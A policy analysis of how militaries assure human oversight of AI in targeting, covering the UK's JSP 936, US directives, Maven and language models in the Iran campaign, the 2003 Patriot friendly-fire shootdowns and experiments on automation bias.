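The expert check in paragraph 180 is only a "should", so a team can leave it out if it has a reason. The paragraph doesn't specify whether the expert should form a view before seeing the AI's answer, or how much time the check needs. An expert who glances at a finished list and signs it arguably satisfies the wording. A project could make the provision much stronger by specifying what the expert must consult and recording how often the expert changes the result.

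### Training people to work without the machine

The ministry considers it "essential" for training to include unusual cases that stress the human-machine team and force it to revert to other ways of working. At headquarters, for example, an instructor might switch off the list of suspect vehicles halfway through an exercise.

Suppose the officers can process 60 reports an hour with the list and 12 without it. If reports keep arriving at the old rate, 48 more go unread every hour. More practice might raise 12 to 15 but would not close the gap. The exercise would show that headquarters needs either more staff or a rule for deciding which reports to drop. Until it had one or the other, "revert to manual" would not be an adequate fallback in the safety case.

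JSP 936 also considers training in which people and AI learn from each other's behaviour, and requires case-by-case assurance of such teams. This could be expensive, because if an aircraft adapts to one operator's habits, trial results from that pair may not hold when another operator takes over.

### Who approves the remaining risk

Each use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

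| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister |
| Major | A body with authority across defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

Under this system, a cheap software project can go to a minister even if its cost would never have brought it there.

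But the rating uses residual risk, which the Ministry of Defence defines as the risk that remains if safeguards are "in place and working as intended". When the safeguard is a person, the assessor has to assume that the person will work as intended, which is what needs evidence. Suppose a strike aircraft without an operator would rate as severe. The designers add an approval step, the assessor assumes that the operator will catch most mistakes, and the rating falls to moderate. The decision now stays within the Army, so the senior official who might have asked for the operator's error rate never sees the project. Adding an operator can therefore reduce scrutiny in Britain, as it can under the American software control categories.

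It makes sense to use residual risk because, if officials ignored every safeguard, almost all weapons would rate as critical and the second permanent secretary could not examine them all properly. A better rule would credit each safeguard only with its measured performance. Until someone had tested the operators, the assessor would assume they accepted every proposal when rating the aircraft.

JSP 936 contains other protections. Senior leaders must keep evidence for their decisions about ethical risk, with advice from qualified people. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it. The ministry also singles out AI in kinetic effects, meaning physical attacks, and in novel or contentious uses. It isn't clear whether all of these projects must go to the central AI policy unit, because the sentence that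 requires referral ends with a condition about the level of risk. On one reading, a weapon with a moderate rating could fall below that level and might not have to be referred.

### How well does JSP 936 work in practice?

In October 2025, the Ministry of Defence described its implementation of responsible AI as at a "formative stage". By then, 17 organisations, including the Army and the nuclear weapons establishment AWE, had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit annual statements that their organisations have suitable policies, training and ways to report problems, but they do not test or certify systems.

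A good statement is therefore weak evidence about any particular aircraft, since an organisation can have a sound process for function allocation and still apply it badly. The ministry's public review summarises the statements but gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether any operator has met an acceptance criterion. The review acknowledges that every organisation's statement identified a need for more qualified staff, and that the ministry was still turning its general policy into guidance for specific uses.

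In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the text of JSP 936 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* lists human-AI interaction as another and reports their conclusion that JSP 936 is a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Because the study interprets requirements, it can show where project teams are likely to struggle, but not how many have failed.

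The policy makes their concern about evidence easy to understand. Risk owners decide whether the evidence is adequate, and it must be "commensurate" with the reliance placed on the system. Two risk owners could reach opposite decisions from the same trial of 50 operators, and the policy sets no threshold for determining which of them was wrong.

Interviewees have described similar problems. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), written for the Alan Turing Institute, draws on 15 interviews with people from government and industry. Participants praised "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety, performance and legality in general, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". They found JSP 936 useful for orienting discussions but wanted more detail. One said colleagues see assurance as standing still and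 value it less than delivery.

Fifteen interviews across defence, national security and policing are too few to measure how common these views are, and companies that sell assurance have an interest in finding that the ministry needs more of it. Still, the interviews are consistent with the ministry's own account of its staff shortage. Karner and colleagues also found no certification scheme for the companies that provide AI assurance. A project team that lacks expertise may therefore have to hire outside help without being able to judge its quality.

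One interviewee proposed that government should set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers should produce evidence against them, and government should then validate the system with its own or independent tests. This would work for human oversight only if the thresholds covered operators as well as software. A supplier can test its classifier in a laboratory, but to test operators it usually needs the armed forces to provide realistic crews, shifts and orders.

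### The pressure to move faster

In June 2026, the defence secretary and other leaders told staff that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) announces a taskforce whose work includes AI for intelligence, planning and swarms of uncrewed systems. It also promises a legal and ethical framework for AI, but does not explain how this framework will relate to JSP 936.

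The ministry plans to explore with the government's AI Security Institute how to rapidly evaluate any model "from any supplier for any task". Quick evaluations could reveal how often a classifier mislabels buses, but the ministry would need separate trials of the complete system to learn what an operator does with the wrong labels. Karner and colleagues see a similar limit in testing competitions, which do not easily cover AI once it is part of a larger platform.

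The letter also asks for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use". JSP 936 asks users to calibrate their trust, which means relying on a system only as far as its performance in the current conditions justifies. The two aims are compatible if staff learn where a tool fails as they learn to use it. But if managers treat doubt as resistance to change, operators may become less willing to reject a tool's proposals.

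Procurement is also getting faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a three-month route for software and AI that opened in April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. There may still be time for trials after the three months and before a system enters service, but the contract has to secure access to the data, updates and test versions they will need. In October 2025, a minister confirmed that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as AI built within the ministry, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

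*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) noted in the autumn that a new government had reaffirmed these ambitions. Campaigners are more critical. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) also criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. This would be a serious problem for assurance. Monitoring a strike aircraft's performance requires finding out who was in the vehicles it hit, because otherwise a wrong proposal that the operator accepted would look like a success.

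There is also some evidence that checking can be informal. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), citing a freedom of information request, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Checking a policy paper is much less dangerous than approving a strike, but if headquarters adopted the same practice, the "relevant expert" in paragraph 180 could be whichever staff member was using the document, regardless of their expertise.

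### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the treaty to review whether international law would prohibit the use of new weapons, means or methods of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

A commander can still use a strike aircraft unlawfully after it passes its Article 36 review, so each attack needs its own legal decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the rules that apply to every attack: commanders must distinguish military objectives from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions.

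Lawyers can learn a great deal about a conventional bomb from its blast radius and accuracy, but for the strike aircraft they also need to know how the classifier and the operator perform together. Suppose the pair wrongly approves strikes on 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles on desert roads and 1 in 50 in towns. The lawyers might approve the aircraft for desert roads and prohibit its use in towns. They could not make that distinction if the developer gave them only an average error rate across both settings.

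Article 36 requires a legal conclusion but prescribes no test method, maximum error rate or duty to publish, so the amount of evidence depends on what each state's lawyers insist on seeing. It also doesn't specify when an update turns an approved weapon into a new one. If the ministry retrains the classifier or gives the operator two more aircraft, the conditions behind the original approval may no longer hold. JSP 936 helps a little by requiring teams to take legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards. A team could also list the changes that would trigger another review.

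### Which international frameworks demand evidence?

Beyond national policy and Article 36, the main international efforts range from statements of principle to proposals for certification.

| Framework | Current force | Evidence or principles? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Political commitment by members | Principles |
| NATO's responsible AI certification standard | Still in development in late 2024 | Would need evidence to support a certificate |
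| European Defence Agency papers of 2025 | Guidance | Advice, with a worked case |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but excludes purely military AI | Evidence for high-risk civilian systems |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva | Experts have yet to draft the rules | Undecided |

NATO's principles include lawfulness, accountability, reliability and "governability", which covers the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle sets no deadline for doing so, but an assurer could test it by measuring how long an operator takes to deactivate the strike aircraft.

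A NATO review board has been developing the certification standard, with British support. The Ministry of Defence expects the work to inform later versions of JSP 936. A British officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, so a shared certificate could save effort when Britain uses an ally's system. However, a certificate for the classifier would not show whether British operators can supervise it. Their training, rules of engagement and number of aircraft to watch may differ, so British forces would still need to run trials with their own crews.

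In 2025 the European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU states, published papers on trustworthy AI that use an armed drone as a worked example. A worked example can show developers what to look for more clearly than a list of principles. But the agency cannot compel a national ministry to follow the example, and it provides no evidence about any real drone until someone runs the tests.

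The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on human oversight, but it excludes AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of individual states and that international law is a better framework for lethal force. The Act therefore doesn't cover a vehicle classifier built solely for the strike aircraft. If the company also sells the classifier for a civilian purpose, the Act can cover that use, and if the use is high-risk, the company needs evidence that people can oversee the system.

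A defence ministry could reuse some of that evidence. Under JSP 936, it would first have to identify the "military delta", the differences between civilian and military use, and test for any loss of performance. Even if the classifier works well on a border road where drivers ignore the camera, it might work badly in a war where soldiers paint lorries to look like ambulances.

In diplomacy, Britain has mostly supported discussion and shared principles. In October 2026, an MP asked how the government was working with others to regulate military AI. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentioned a UN resolution Britain had co-sponsored, follow-up talks on practical ways to reduce risk, and work with NATO, but not binding rules.

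On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

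The drafters could require "meaningful human control" and leave each state to decide what that means. This would be the easiest text to agree on, but two states could claim compliance with very different weapons. The drafters could instead require every state to test operators with realistic but wrong proposals before fielding a weapon. That would produce better evidence, but armies are unlikely to show rivals where their classifiers fail, so other states would have to take the results on trust. Limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate would be simpler to state and test. They would still be hard to verify from outside, because an army could remove them with a software update the day after an inspection.

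## Are decision-support systems held to the same standard as weapons?

The UN talks concern autonomous weapons, and US Directive 3000.09 also covers only weapons. But much of the AI that armed forces use in targeting is software on headquarters computers that finds, ranks or proposes targets, and the weapon that hits them may contain no AI. In the United States, this software does not need the two senior approvals that many autonomous weapons need. Other rules apply, but the checks they require mostly cover the software in general or one target at a time. These checks reveal little about how the software affects which targets people consider.

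### Where advice becomes part of a weapon

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems." The Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons with the related equipment, personnel and means of delivery. Targeting software could arguably count as related equipment, but the Pentagon does not seem to read the directive that way. A House committee drafted text that would bring such software under the directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change."

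The same software therefore has to pass the directive's tests on board the strike aircraft, but not on a headquarters computer.

An assurer can test the technical boundary between decision support and weapons by tracing every path from the software's output to the release of a weapon and checking whether a weapon could be released if nobody acted. If so, the software is part of a weapon. But this test would not detect an officer who approves 50 targets at once without reading them, because on paper the officer selected all 50.

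Britain avoids some of this problem because JSP 936 covers planning tools as well as weapons.

### The rules that do apply

| Rules | Evidence they ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Software acquisition | Strategies for testing, cybersecurity and support, and tests as developers release new versions | How to show that people can oversee a model |
| The Pentagon's AI principles | Defined uses, testing within those uses, traceable data and methods, a way to switch the system off | How good the results must be |
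| System safety (MIL-STD-882E) | Analysis and tests that depend on the software's control category | Whether a team may call the software merely "influential" |
| Targeting procedure | Intelligence on each target, checks and approval | Which targets the software left out |
| Law of war | Feasible steps to verify each target and limit civilian harm | How to test the software beforehand |

The Pentagon buys most custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, which is designed for quick, repeated releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical conventional one through the pathway's planning phase. At each step, they checked whether the rules gave the programme office explicit, partial or no guidance. The rules covered cybersecurity and modular development well, but gave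 weak or no guidance on training data, when to retrain a model and what to do if its performance declines. Guidance on human oversight is scattered across supplementary documents, so each office has to interpret it for itself. The study examined documents, so it can't show how many real programmes have missed something.

The targeting rules are much more specific. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual on how to identify and approve targets correctly. But the manual was written when people did most of the searching, and checking a proposed target can't reveal a better one that nobody proposed.

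The law of war requires precautions in every attack, including feasible steps to verify that the target is military. But states can disagree about whether targeting software counts as a means or method of warfare and so needs an Article 36 review.

### One target, from database to strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. The software company Palantir builds its successor, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a digital map. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US regional command uses the system and that there is a plan to give it stable funding as a "program of record". The journalist Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), counts more than 179 data feeds into it.

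Suppose an old database lists a walled compound as a military vehicle depot, but the army left two years ago and a clinic has since opened there. Recent satellite images show lorries at the gate, which are delivering medical supplies. The table follows the compound through the stages of the published US targeting process, with staff using a system like Maven. The numbers are invented, and Maven's screens may show more or less than the table does.

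| Stage | What the software does | What people decide | What they see of the discarded options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | Nothing | The commander gives priority to enemy transport | All the options staff present |
| Finding | Filters 2,000 sites down to 200 | Analysts choose what to search for | The other 1,800 only if they go looking |
| Ranking | Puts the compound 12th of 200 | A targeting officer sends the top 40 for development | The names and scores of the other 160 |
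| Checking | Collects images and reports in a folder | Analysts check the facts, and lawyers advise | Nothing the software left out of the folder |
| Choosing a weapon | Proposes aircraft and bombs | Planners select a combination | Perhaps the next few combinations |
| Approving | Displays the finished proposal | The commander approves or rejects it | Usually very little |
| Assessing | Compares images from before and after | Analysts judge the result | Nothing about targets never chosen |

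People make decisions at every stage, but those at later stages can choose only from what earlier stages left. Checking offers the best chance to discover the clinic. If a report on the clinic's opening spells the street name differently, the software may leave the report out of the folder. The lawyer and the commander would then both see a consistent case for a depot, and their approvals would add little protection.

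*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, because they pose different problems. In this example, a processing error puts the wrong facts in the folder, while a nomination error sends analysts to the wrong folder. An assurer needs separate tests for each. Opening a sample of the 1,800 excluded sites would help test for nomination errors, but not for processing errors.

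### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, and Bloomberg revealed the revision in June. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's report, a human operator starts each action under the existing approach, while the new text anticipates systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from operations. Another official said the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

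Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". He concludes that commanders will supervise AI-initiated strikes, with a veto, instead of approving each one in advance. The published phrases don't establish that, because an "action" could be sending a drone to photograph the compound again, which might reveal the clinic. It could also be a nomination of the compound as a target that goes ahead unless an officer objects. Sending the drone would need little assurance beyond normal flight safety, while the nomination would need evidence that officers notice and object in time.

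The drafters warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, according to Wondrasek. Until the Pentagon releases the text, outsiders can't tell whether it turns this warning into a requirement to measure anything.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 in Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", and said people would always make the final decisions on what to strike. Central Command said US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

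The most specific official evidence comes from a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the declaration. The statement establishes that a language model played some part in the process, but that part could have been anything from ranking targets to summarising weather reports.

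Other accounts rely on journalists' sources. The Washington Post reported that Maven, combined with Anthropic's model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure matches the official number of targets hit, but the official count is not evidence that AI proposed all of them, because forces may also have hit targets that people had prepared years earlier.

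No public evidence proves that an AI error caused the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which reportedly killed about 120 children. By July, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation, but reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that reporting is right, part of the failure was in the ordinary checks that are supposed to make advisory software safe.

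The pace of the campaign is weaker evidence of careless approval than it seems. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would each have 72 minutes per target, and more for any target prepared before the war. Manson reports that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. At 5,000 a day, the same 50 teams would have about 14 minutes per target. The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the number of targets, but the Pentagon has not released it.

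### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with human teams in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Software developers worked alongside military battle managers, who solved simulated problems with and without the tools. In the second experiment, in 2025, participants had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The Air Force reported that the tools made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

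In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described a test in which AI produced 10 courses of action in about 10 seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI's plans were workable, and some of the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather.

The third experiment gave much better results. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People working without AI took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard. This is good evidence that a planning tool can outperform a hurried staff on a defined problem, and it weakens the assumption that human planning is the safe baseline.

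Only the best tool scored 97%, and a command might buy a different one. The Air Force ran the experiments and announced the results itself, and simulated problems leave out much of the confusion of a real headquarters. Two companies' tools averaged about 300 solutions per problem, so even if 97% were workable, about 9 would not be. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to read them all, so in practice the software would also have to choose which ones to show.

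The experiments also measured whether a plan would work, not whether the target was correct. Judges would call a plan to bomb the compound viable if it had the right aircraft, enough fuel and a suitable bomb, even if it would destroy a clinic.

### Should advice face a weapons review?

The case for treating advisory software like a weapon is that it can determine the outcome before anyone approves a strike. Annett and Giordano argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that a request to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. Witnesses also told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

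The compound example supports this argument. The commander does approve the strike, but based on a folder that the software assembled, and rejecting the strike would require a reason that isn't in the folder. Accuracy is also a concern at the finding stage. In early tests reported by Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These figures are too old to describe the current system.

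Opponents reply that a commander still makes the decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also holds that targeting remains a command process. Advisory software also reaches far more people and changes far more often than a missile. If every update to a digital map needed approval from three senior officials, staff would go back to using untested spreadsheets.

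On this view, the existing checks should save the clinic, and they would if an analyst looked at recent evidence from outside the folder or if the clinic were on the no-strike list. But if that list and the software both rely on the old database, they will have the same error. Clark adds that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work. Software that replaces several of them also removes their checks, even if the same commander signs at the end.

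The case for better evidence is therefore stronger than the case for a full senior review. Several of the directive's requirements would suit advisory software with little change, including realistic tests, retests after updates, clear displays and auditable data. Programmes would also need to test what the software leaves out and whether reviewers catch its errors. Experiments on approval quality show that reviewers cannot be relied on to do so.

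Some protections could be built into the work itself. Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert to keep the analyst who finds a target separate from the commander who authorises the strike, hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and require a one-sentence rationale. An analyst who had to write why the compound was *still* a depot would have some reason to look for recent evidence. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends sending data and evaluation teams to the regional commands. This makes sense because commands can change how they use the software long after the original tests.

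Congress has considered extending oversight requirements to decision-support systems. The House text would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. The Senate text covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would require training in questioning and overriding it. Neither had become law by early December. The House's phrase "materially influence" could cover almost anything a planner reads, so the Pentagon would still have to distinguish, for example, a target-ranking tool from a weather forecast.

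### Language models and agents

An image classifier has one task, so testers can show it 10,000 pictures of vehicles and count its mistakes, but a general language model might be used to summarise reports, rank targets and draft the legal justification. In *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a defence official described how staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it which to strike first. People would then vet the answer.

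Under the Pentagon's principles, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. The principles and the policy are compatible, since a contract can permit many uses while each command approves only a few. But testing how well a model summarises reports does not show that it can rank targets, and an officer can switch from one task to the other by typing a new question.

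The wording of the officer's question also affects the answer. If asked why the compound is a good target, the model may list the lorries and omit the clinic, but it may find the report about the clinic if asked what could make the strike unlawful. Language models can also invent facts and citations, and a justification written by the same model that ranked the compound is not an independent check, so the reviewer needs to open the original reports.

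An agent is software that carries out several steps towards a goal by itself. It might search a database, redirect a drone, rank the results, choose a bomb and draft a strike order. Just Security observes that it isn't clear where such systems fit in the Pentagon's definitions of autonomy. If the agent can send the order to a weapon without a person selecting the target, the agent and the weapon together should count as an autonomous weapon, even though the agent is at headquarters. If it stops at a draft, it is still decision support, but the person who reads the draft has to judge all five steps at once.

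If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 90% of the time. An agent's errors may also build on one another. Once the agent has accepted the old database entry, it may send the drone to count lorries instead of looking for patients. The analyst would have a better chance of finding the clinic with an approval step after the search, before the agent has chosen what else to look at, than with a second signature on the finished order.

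## How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Human oversight of the US Army's Patriot air defence system failed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Experiments have since measured how often people follow a machine's wrong advice, though mostly with students or members of the public.

### Two friendly aircraft

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, every launch needs approval, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto a launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, argues that this mode suited Safeguard's task but not the more crowded airspace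 where Patriot works.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, but the Tornado didn't answer, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without the aircrew knowing. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both people in the Tornado.

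The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several other contributing factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed radio link to their headquarters and couldn't see the wider picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

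After this shooting, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Hawley describes how this arrangement led to the second shooting. Electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at once, so taking them off standby launched an interceptor. It hit and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

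### What the reviews concluded

US Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. A crew can therefore follow the rules and still approve a machine's mistake.

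The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the computer mistook only 1 sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would be relying on a much less reliable system than the 1 in 10,000 error rate suggests.

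The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

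Hawley's account is harsher. He warned the army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, and writes that the army then reduced its crews' training and experience. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He has an interest in showing that his warning was right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that training encouraged crews to trust the system.

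### The two errors a reviewer makes

A reviewer can approve bad advice or reject good advice. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 30 of those but also rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations | 902 | 48 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

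The reviewer reduced the share of wrong recommendations among those that took effect from 5% to about 2%, but missed 40% of the machine's mistakes. Of the 78 recommendations the reviewer rejected, 48 were correct.

A more suspicious reviewer might catch 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations but also reject 285 (30%) of the sound ones. Fewer than 1% of the approved recommendations would then be wrong. Whether that is better depends on the task. Rejecting a sound strike proposal may only delay an attack, but a ship may be lost if the reviewer rejects a sound missile warning.

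As the machine improves, a larger share of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. If only 5 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the first reviewer catches 3 of them and rejects about 50 sound ones. A reviewer who learns this has good reason to object less often. Experimental evidence fits this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

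Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

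### Experiments with unreliable advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when a machine contradicts them. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

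In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample reversed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but after a disagreement only 54% of their final answers were right.

The second experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* moved the task online, with 423 participants. They reversed their answers 67% of the time when the machine disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A humanlike robot made little difference, since people still reversed their answers in 65% of disagreements when the machine displayed only a text box during the task.

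These figures come from a task designed to make people unsure. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who changed it. The results are good evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine they know little about, but the researchers did not intend the task to model real military targeting.

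Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to Patriot's. They had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or fully hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and they could then change their answer.

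People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates Holbrook and colleagues found, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed. If the advice was right about half the time, it would have contradicted people in about half the rounds, and they would have changed their answer in perhaps 46% of those. The 46% still wouldn't measure automation bias directly, because some of the changes corrected a mistake.

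The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 29%, for people with moderate familiarity with AI. It was 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to follow a machine, which is a concern for anyone planning a one-hour introductory course. The figure for the most familiar people is less certain because few people in the sample knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions fully correctly.

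In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, twelve people, including students, officer trainees and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated armed drones. The software gave them one of four levels of help. At the highest level, it armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' warning. During the mission, a text message sometimes cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked it.

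Each operator completed a quieter session with 7 unexpected events and a busier one with 13. As a group, they destroyed one cancelled target in a nominal 24 chances in the quieter sessions (about 4%) and seven in a nominal 36 chances in the busier ones (about 19%).

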